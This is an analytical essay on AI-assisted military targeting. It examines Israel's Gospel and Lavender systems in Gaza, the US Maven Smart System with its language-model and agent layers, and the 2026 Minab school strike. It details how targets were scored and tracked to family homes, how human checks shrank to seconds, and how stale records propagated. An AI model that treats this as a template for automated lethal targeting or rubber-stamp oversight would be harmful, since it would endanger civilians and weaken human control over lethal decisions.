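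Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets with military value after a few weeks of striking 100 to 200 a day. In 2023 it struck about 430 a day for five weeks and then continued. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December. Faster target production removed the shortage that had limited earlier bombing campaigns. The software could not have done this alone, because far more houses qualified as targets once the army began to mark the homes of junior Hamas members, which it had not regularly done before.

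The army said that the Gospel allowed precise strikes with "minimal damage to non-combatants". That claim is about each strike, but total civilian harm also depends on the number of strikes, and the daily rate was nearly four times that of 2014. Even if the Gospel had halved the civilian deaths in an average strike, the daily total would have almost doubled.

### How Lavender scores people

Before this war, the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior commander, find his address and find out when he was at home. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. B. said that nobody knew who the junior members were, because Israel had not routinely tracked them.

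Lavender's developers trained it on data about known militants. It searches surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.

According to the Guardian, the officers did not disclose which data the developers used. The features usually cited come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that +972 Magazine attributes to the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that built Lavender. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. The book describes a similar system but does not name Lavender, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that Lavender uses these features.

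If Lavender does use changes of phone and address to identify militants, the war would have made it less accurate. By late 2023 the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people in Gaza. Families moved repeatedly, and people lost phones or gave them away, so behaviour unusual enough to suggest a militant in peacetime had become ordinary.

The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Some of this probably came from the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among its examples. Lavender would then have learned to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy.

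### What 90 percent means for 37,000 names

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender's lists and judged 90 percent correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists wholesale. If the same accuracy held for all 37,000 names, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This estimate does not measure how many people the army killed by mistake. B. spoke of killing "thousands" from the automated lists, but no officer said how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

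The 10 percent is a share of the people marked, not a false alarm rate. Dividing the 3,700 errors by Gaza's 2.3 million residents gives a false alarm rate of about 0.16 percent, close to the 0.18 percent of SKYNET's first random forest. Lavender's list could still be mostly right because its targets made up a far larger share of the population than SKYNET's did. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, or one resident in 77.

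Sampling error is the least of several reasons to doubt the 90 percent accuracy figure. With a sample of 300, the true error rate would probably lie between 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

A bigger problem is that the staff may have defined a correct result too broadly. +972 Magazine reports that they checked the sample for "affiliation with Hamas", and Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an army. If they used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

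The 90 percent accuracy figure is also hard to reconcile with the list at its longest, when it had 37,000 names. At that accuracy, 33,300 of them would be correct, but pre-war estimates gave Hamas's military wing only 25,000 to 30,000 members. If all 30,000 were on the list, they would make up 81 percent of it. Islamic Jihad's fighters were also on the list and may account for the difference. If they don't, the estimates were too low, "operative" covered more than fighters, or accuracy had dropped.

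The list's accuracy had probably dropped if the threshold had been lowered since the sample was taken. "In a day without targets," B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." If the score is at all informative, people with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so each reduction adds people who are less likely to be militants than the average person already on the list.

If a strict threshold marked 20,000 people, 90 percent of them militants, the list would contain 2,000 errors. Lowering the threshold to add 17,000 people, 60 percent of them militants, would add 6,800 errors. The list of 37,000 would then contain 8,800 errors and be 76 percent correct. The 20,000 and the 60 percent are invented because nobody has published the real values. An officer who remembered the sample would still believe that 90 percent of the names were correct. B. described a change in this direction. He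 said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the machine began to produce "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

### Twenty seconds

According to the officers, the only check on a junior target's identity before a strike was whether the target was a man. B. spent about 20 seconds on it, usually listening to a voice. The army believed that neither group had women in its military wing, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. The check could show that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son, his brother or a stranger, and B. said that these undetected cases made up most of Lavender's errors.

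Officers did not have to ask why Lavender had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence, so it hardly mattered whether anyone could have explained the model. Organisations normally try to train automation bias out of their staff, but here, if the testimony is right, following the machine was the procedure. The officers said their superiors asked them to treat its output much like an order.

The checks were short mainly because the protocol required so little, not because there were so many names. B. said that he checked dozens of targets a day, and sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, though other tasks may have filled the rest of his shift. A hundred analysts working ten-hour days could have reviewed all 37,000 names in 37 days, spending an hour on each. That would have slowed the bombing considerably, and the army decided that it was not worth it. Another officer defended the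 decision, saying that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

B. also offered a better defence, which was that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and he may well have been right about the soldier. But none of the officers reported how often human analysts erred on the same names, so we can't compare the 90 percent figure with human accuracy. The army could also have used both, by giving the system's scores to analysts who had time to check them.

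### From a name to a house

Once an officer had approved a name, other software searched for the man. One such program, Where's Daddy?, tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have entered his family home. The officers said homes were the easiest place to find people, because the surveillance system could link everyone to a house.

For junior targets, the army preferred unguided bombs, which were cheaper and usually destroyed the whole building. An officer then compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a preset limit. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, though at first "you didn't really count people". It later fell to five and rose again. Another officer remembered a limit of 20.

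Sources in the two investigations gave conflicting accounts of how well the army could estimate those deaths. A source in 2023 said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." The officers in 2024 described automated estimates that were often wrong, and strikes on houses that the target had already left.

There is some evidence for this step besides testimony. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) examines four of the army's digital tools, including the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?. It describes data that the organisation found in the source code of the army's public evacuation website, where the army had apparently left it by mistake. The data included the surnames of the largest extended families in each block, and seemed to come from systems that monitored people's movements and projected civilian harm from attacks in particular areas. This supports the claim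 that the army automated such projections, but an estimate for an area is a poor guide to who is in a particular house at night.

### The army's account

The army rejects most of these claims, and replies most fully in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The army says it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It says such systems only help analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions.

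The army says it weighs military advantage against expected harm to civilians for each strike individually, never by category, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. Commanders must make that judgement on what they know beforehand, so the result of a strike does not determine whether it was lawful. The army reviews each target and chooses a weapon to suit it. Most of its munitions are precision-guided, and it describes unguided bombs as standard weapons that its aircraft release at a calculated point for accuracy. It accuses Hamas of using civilians as human shields by operating from homes, hospitals and schools, and the six officers partly agreed. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

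UPI (2024) reported that spokesman Nadav Shoshani also publicly defended the use of Lavender four days after the investigation appeared. The dispute is therefore about Lavender's function rather than its existence.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the army's and the officers' accounts "at least partially consonant". In both, software goes through the data first and a person approves the result. The army describes what its directives require of that person and the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the directives or superiors told them that a voice check was enough.

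The denial that the army predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. +972 Magazine obtained a recording and the slides. He said that his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that the army had first used the machine in May 2021, but he insisted that people made the final decisions. The machine may have been a forerunner of Lavender or a different system, but ranking people by their resemblance to militants is prediction in the ordinary sense.

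Later publications have added more analysis than evidence. *Stop Saying "AI"*, from February 2026, acknowledges that information on Lavender still comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli analysts. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) treats a June 2025 statement by a United Nations special rapporteur as confirmation that the army uses the systems to generate lists of targets, but the passage it quotes names the systems without giving new evidence of how officers used them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but also that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

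### Errors, permitted deaths and pace

Lavender's mistakes were probably not the main reason for the civilian deaths, although public debate often treats them that way. One of the officers, A., described a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses and has identified the right man in 90 of them. Those 90 strikes kill 900 civilians. The other ten kill 110, because the supposed militant is a civilian too. Misidentification then accounts for 110 of 1,010 civilian deaths, or 11 percent. At 76 percent accuracy, it would account for about a quarter. The remaining deaths result from the decision to bomb a family's home and accept ten civilian deaths, and they would occur even if Lavender identified every target correctly.

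Almost all the evidence of errors comes from the officers. Their descriptions of how mistakes arose are specific and technically credible, but there is no public count of men whom Lavender misidentified and the army then killed. Such a count would have to exclude other kinds of mistake. For example, a strike on an apartment building in Gaza City on 10 October 2023 killed 40 people, and Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived there but was out at the time.

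The evidence on the army's tolerance for civilian deaths is stronger, because some of it is on the record. The army's spokesman said on 9 October that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The air force's chief of staff said that it no longer fired small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". According to United Nations figures, 6,120 of those killed in the first month came from 1,340 families, which fits a campaign against homes. By the fourteenth day, officials in Gaza had counted about 3,000 dead children and women. The officers said that the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists at about that time, and that Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool until then.

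The exact limits of 15 and 20 are less certain because each comes from a single officer. They would be extraordinary by American standards. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, said that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that no fixed number for a category of targets can make every strike proportionate. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis which found that Lavender itself violates humanitarian law. Whether it does depends partly on the duty to verify targets.

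The officers also disagree about how long the army hunted junior militants this way. One officer, E., said it did so on a large scale only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said tens of thousands of Lavender's names went into the tracking software a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, much of that campaign took place before the army approved Lavender's lists, and the 37,000 names are weak evidence of how many people it attacked.

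Pace is the best documented of the three because the army published its own totals, but the evidence for its effect on reviewers is testimony. "They really shouted at us," B. said of the demand for more targets. David Kovar, a specialist with US Defense Department contracts, told The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that Israel "weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets. Kovar was judging from outside, and the officers' account differs slightly. They said a person approved each name but checked almost nothing.

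Pressure for targets also makes the other two problems worse. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) models how the threshold, the spread of scores and the time available for review determine how well such a system works. It assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. In Gaza, a lower threshold added the doubtful names that most needed careful review when commanders wanted results soonest. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the systems also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The testimony cannot prove that this was the motive, but a recommendation and recorded approval for each house would look like individual review even if nobody had reviewed much.

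Some of the decisions with the largest effects were about whom to track rather than which strikes to approve. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He said this made sense to him at the time and seemed "a serious decision" only later.

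## Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Like the Gospel, the American military's Maven Smart System gathers intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 because its drones recorded more footage than analysts could watch. The project's aim was to train software to label objects in the video. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using the Maven Smart System.

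### From drone video to a common platform

Project Maven's first director was Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel. Kraus (2026) describes the project's origins in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about it. A colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to demonstrate software that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This impressed the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from the book, writes that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI for targeting as well as for sorting video. Cukor also insisted on sending barely tested software to real wars, arguing that it could improve only there.

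The first users, special operations troops in Somalia, received the software in December 2017, found it useless and disconnected it. According to Shortform's *Katrina Manson on 'Project Maven'*, early models mistook trees for people and clouds for school buses. The troops gradually found uses for it, and during one raid it detected somebody hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

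Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main partner and built the Maven Smart System, which displays the detections alongside other intelligence. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. From 2022 the corps used it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, which it called "points of interest". It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

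CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington research institute, reports that the system had over 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and that the number doubled after the war with Iran began. In March the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. Every combatant command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

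### From data feed to damage assessment

Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Probasco (2024) explains in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study, that the platform restricts which data each user can open and adapts the screen to their role or clearance. This makes it possible to share the platform with allies, but two officers looking at the same target may see different evidence for it.

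Computer-vision models, which are networks trained to find objects in images, scan the pictures and video. Training one can take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Each object a model finds appears on the screen in a yellow box. The user can look at the image and judge whether the box contains a tank, which is a much better check than Lavender's users had when they listened to a voice. But the user cannot see why the model drew the box, and the screen does not mark any tanks the model missed.

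A person then confirms or rejects the label. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. CSIS writes that the platform speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no measurement of it. One officer told Manson that his own approvals went "Accept. Accept. Accept." Even a careful check of an image covers only what is visible from above, so it can confirm that a box contains a building, but often not what people now use the building for.

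Detections and other intelligence appear on one map. Analysts used to work with several unconnected systems, and sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor has said that they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Users can now switch from a satellite image to other sensors' data on the same map, which makes it easier to check a target. However, CSIS does not mention any warning against double counting when two feeds carry the same original report.

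When the user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. CSIS does not explain how the algorithm weighs these factors, or whether a user can see or change the weights, so the ranking may be opaque even though the numbers behind it are visible. None of the three factors concerns people near the target. The platform can display where civilians are, but displaying them does not rank the options by how many civilians each would endanger.

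The user can order the strike from the same screen. The Kentucky National Guard says one of its artillery units can pass confirmed targets to the Army's fire-control software, which generates the fire mission. An 18th Airborne Corps officer told C4ISRNET that passing a target now takes less than a minute. The person who fires may see very little of the evidence. In an example a Palantir representative gave Janes, a message goes straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

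After a strike, users can watch its effects through drones and other sensors and store their damage assessments in the platform. They can also open this footage, but it shows whether a building collapsed more clearly than who was inside.

### What language models and agents add

Computer vision marks individual objects, and language models help analysts interpret them as a group. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time, and help analysts interpret the enemy's intent and develop courses of action. These tasks belong to Levels 2 and 3 of the JDL model, where answers are hardest to check.

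The user receives a summary and may be able to open the detections behind it, but probably does not have time to read thousands of them. The user can also ask the model for an explanation, but these explanations are not always reliable.

Accounts differ on how close the language models come to choosing targets. Maven used Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war, while the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over limits on its use. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude is a sophisticated interface that helps other modules work together and does not directly recommend targets. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan calls Claude "an additional reasoning layer".

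Palantir's own examples blur this distinction. In one that CSIS describes, drone detections went to an agent, a language model that can carry out tasks using other software. The agent then recommended next steps. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a tool that goes further. Even an agent that never names a target influences the choice of target if it selects which detections the commander reads about.

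### How often the detections are right

The publicly available accuracy figures come from journalists. Some are from Manson's book and are repeated in Kraus's *Point, click, destroy* and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Others are from news reports and are repeated in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* and by Nordot.

| Setting | Result | Source of the figure |
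|---|---|---|
| Drone video, Middle East, December 2017 | About 80 percent accurate after a week | Defense One, in Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Manson, in Kraus |
| First models in unfamiliar terrain | Below 30 percent, at times below 10 | Manson, in Bot Mutiny |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70 percent, then 30 | Manson, in *Point, click, destroy* |
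| Identifying tanks | About 60 percent; soldiers 84 percent | Bloomberg, in Nordot |
| Identifying tanks in snow | About 30 percent | Bloomberg, in Nordot |

The Somalia figure is the share of boxes that were wrong, while the tank figures appear to be the share of tanks that the software identified. To judge how likely a box is to be right, a commander would also need the false alarm rate, which is missing from all of these reports. Suppose the software finds 60 percent of targets on the earlier desert road, where one vehicle in a hundred is a target. If it also marks 1 percent of the other vehicles, 38 percent of its boxes are right, but if it marks 5 percent of them, only 11 percent are right.

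The drop in accuracy in snow is easier to interpret, because the models had been trained on images of dusty ground. They also performed poorly on Philippine jungle and on Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Probasco reports that soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, and in one case worked with the developers to improve an algorithm that had deteriorated in changing weather. They could presumably do this because they could compare the boxes with the pictures.

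Software that is worse than a soldier at identifying tanks can still find many more of them. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If soldiers identify 84 percent of the tanks in the images they review but have time for only a tenth of the images, they find about 8 percent of all the tanks. If software that identifies 60 percent scans every image and soldiers check only what it flags, together they could find about 50 percent, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. This is the best argument for Maven, and it depends on people having time to check what the software flags.

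### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. They start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

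Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. The study does not measure performance because it examined how the Army developed the system, and because the system's details were too sensitive to publish. "Performance" could therefore mean targets per day, time per target or the share of targets that were correct. The Iraq cell was also fighting a real war, while the corps was shooting at practice targets with company engineers on hand.

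CSIS quotes Probasco's wording and calls the result the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which developed Maven's computer-vision models, made the same comparison. He may have seen better data, but he gave no further details, so his statement adds little evidence.

Large staff savings are still plausible because so much of the old work was moving data by hand. The Army hopes to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 people divided these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, and nobody would have time to check a colleague's work.

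### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) credits that figure to The Washington Post. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the later total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

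CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. An NGA official made a similar claim to Manson, saying that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. But The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* describes the first day as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If so, American forces struck more than 500 targets in that attack without Maven.

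The two claims may be compatible if the official meant targets that a staff can find and approve from scratch in a day, since an opening attack can draw on a list that planners prepared long before. The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, which software cannot increase. After the first day, the average in Iran was about 320 targets a day, far below 5,000, so the software's speed probably did not limit the campaign.

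None of these figures shows how many targets had been correctly identified. A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab.

A different use of AI offers a more convincing example of the benefits. Brennan reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This figure also comes from the military, but the gain is easy to understand, and it is the one that the founders of network-centric warfare promised.

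### The vehicle at Barisha

A correct detection can still lead to civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack during the October 2019 raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on his compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

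The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told NPR that his friends were driving him home. According to Shabibi, the three had just finished work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

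If this account is correct, the software detected a real vehicle, and an accuracy test would count that as a success. But the box could not show who was in the vehicle or why it was there, and the commander had to decide in the middle of a raid. If Maven had missed the vehicle too, the men might well have got home.

Better detection can also save lives. Shortform summarises an example in which the software spotted a farmer in a field that soldiers were about to strike, and they cancelled the attack. Detecting the farmer helped because the soldiers were looking for a reason not to fire.

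### Civilian harm in Somalia

Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Airwars recorded 64 alleged strikes before and 153 after, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

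Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. There were 2.4 times as many strikes, while deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 out of 64 to 31 out of 153, but this could easily be due to chance, which would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

A change of policy explains the increase in strikes better than Maven does, although Maven was meant to find more targets faster and could have contributed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The administration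 also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The number of strikes surged that spring, months before Maven arrived.

The comparison cannot separate these causes because its "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules, and its "after" period falls entirely under them. A fairer test would compare strikes from April to December 2017 with later ones, though it would include few strikes. Troops in Somalia also disconnected the software at first, so Maven may have had no influence on some of the "after" strikes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* acknowledges that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so a change in how thoroughly researchers looked for casualties could also affect the result.

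The longer record also suggests that policy affects the number of strikes. Common Dreams reports 48 strikes in Somalia during President Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone and 51 during President Biden's four years. Strikes became rarer under Biden while Maven was spreading through the military. They increased again after Trump returned to office. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) gives the total up to the end of November.

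Shabibi recognises the problem, calling it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role while the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used it. The analysis concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. This is fair, but the same data could not reliably have detected a reduction either. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians", but the statement Bot Mutiny quotes contains no figures. Better evidence may be hard to get, because US Africa Command stopped publishing estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025.

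### Speed and success

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the United States achieved its military objectives in Iran in less than 40 days. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that still used the Strait of Hormuz. In July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted".

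Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Hammes had made much the same objection to lockout two decades earlier. The article's headline puts more blame on AI than its evidence supports. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, and no targeting software could have determined what would make Iran give in. The war is good evidence that striking targets quickly is not enough to win, but it does not show whether a slower campaign would have gone better.

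Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, was more worried about what happens after a strike. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it only copies existing procedures. Unless someone assesses the effects, he said, nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

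Auditors found a similar lack of assessment in CJADC2, the larger effort that Maven now supports. The Pentagon has pursued CJADC2 under various names since 2019 and describes it as a set of connected capabilities rather than a single system. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion platform, the Joint Fires Network, to deliver those capabilities. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. According to CSIS, the office also found that the services were duplicating one another's work, that data rules restricted sharing, and that people knew too little about the lessons of earlier experiments.

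Maven's expansion since then may have reduced the duplication. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. But a common platform does not supply the missing goals, and the results officials cite most often are still the number of users and the number of targets struck.

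## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. According to officials briefed on the Pentagon's inquiry, American targeting data still listed the building as military.

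The US military was using the Maven Smart System to find and rank targets in this campaign, so the strike quickly became a test case for AI in war. But the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and the public evidence about the old data is much better than the evidence about what the software did with it.

### The attack

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (summer 2026) reports that the first bombs hit Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Teachers in Minab began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. According to a surviving teacher quoted by Airwars (2026), the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16, and a second hit the building less than a minute later.

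A United Nations fact-finding mission published its findings in September. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor, and the second struck the floor above, where children had moved. The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". If so, the missiles were accurate and the error was in how the building had been classified.

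### Why the death tolls differ

Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The UN mission reports at least 156 deaths.

Many reports give higher death tolls, usually 168 and sometimes 175, which came from Iranian officials in the first weeks. Iran's footballers wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup. In April the prosecutor in Minab lowered the official count to 156, which included a six-month-old fetus and a boy whose body nobody had identified. About 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first, and many needed DNA tests, so an early overcount is not surprising.

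Airwars does not rely on a government list alone and looks for an independent source for each name. Its minimum count was 152 at one stage and rose as its researchers found more evidence.

Some early official figures did not add up. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the Iranian judiciary's news agency, which announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls totals 120. Iran had shut down the internet, so outsiders could not easily check the figures. Boys studied on the ground floor, and the prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead, though many reports call the building a girls' school.

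### How the entry went out of date

The school building was part of the base until a wall separated them some time between 2013 and 2016. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a March New York Times article by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, describes later changes visible in satellite images. The nearby watchtowers were gone, the school had three public entrances, and somebody had painted a sports field on the asphalt and covered the walls in blue and pink. The school was still less than 100 yards from the base, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.

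A US official told the Associated Press that at least one American analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years before the strike. The information did not spread far enough among the agencies and military staffs to reach the people who developed targets. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a similar account from Bloomberg, in which some analysts had seen the changes but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database.

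Barnes and colleagues report, citing people briefed on the inquiry, that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, sent Central Command a record that labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. They were responsible for checking the agency's data, and intelligence officers are supposed to compare old records with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March the investigators did not yet know why these checks had not happened, or whether the DIA had newer information that it had failed to send.

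The record may have been so old partly because Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the DIA. The agency had concentrated more on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea.

The attack also hit a public health clinic on the base. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that a wall separated the clinic from the base starting in about 2024, and that the clinic opened in 2025. There is no public evidence on whether the Americans aimed at the clinic. If they did, their data had missed the conversions of both the school and the clinic, roughly a decade apart. That would suggest that nobody was re-examining the compound, which is a bigger fault than losing one note about a school.

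### Why an old entry looks like a fresh one

A record that gives a building's position and category looks the same whether someone checked it last week or ten years ago. As an invented example, suppose analysts were 95 percent sure a building was military when they last inspected it, and 2 percent of such buildings pass into civilian use each year. After ten years without another inspection, the probability that it is still military is 0.95 × 0.98¹⁰, or 78 percent. The risk of hitting a civilian building has risen from 5 percent to 22 percent, although the record has not changed.

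Fusion can make this worse. Suppose a new satellite image shows a building of the right shape at the recorded position. Software matches the image to the record, but a building keeps its outline when it becomes a school. The match is therefore equally likely whether or not the building has become a school, and should leave the probability at 78 percent. If the software treats the match as strong evidence, with the likelihood ratio of 18 from the earlier road example, the displayed probability rises to 98 percent. The painted sports field would have been real evidence, but only if a person or program was looking for signs of civilian use.

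Copies of the record are just as misleading. Central Command officers built a target from the DIA's label. If Maven's map and the strike plan then showed the same label, an officer who compared them would have found that they agreed, but only because they all repeated one old judgement.

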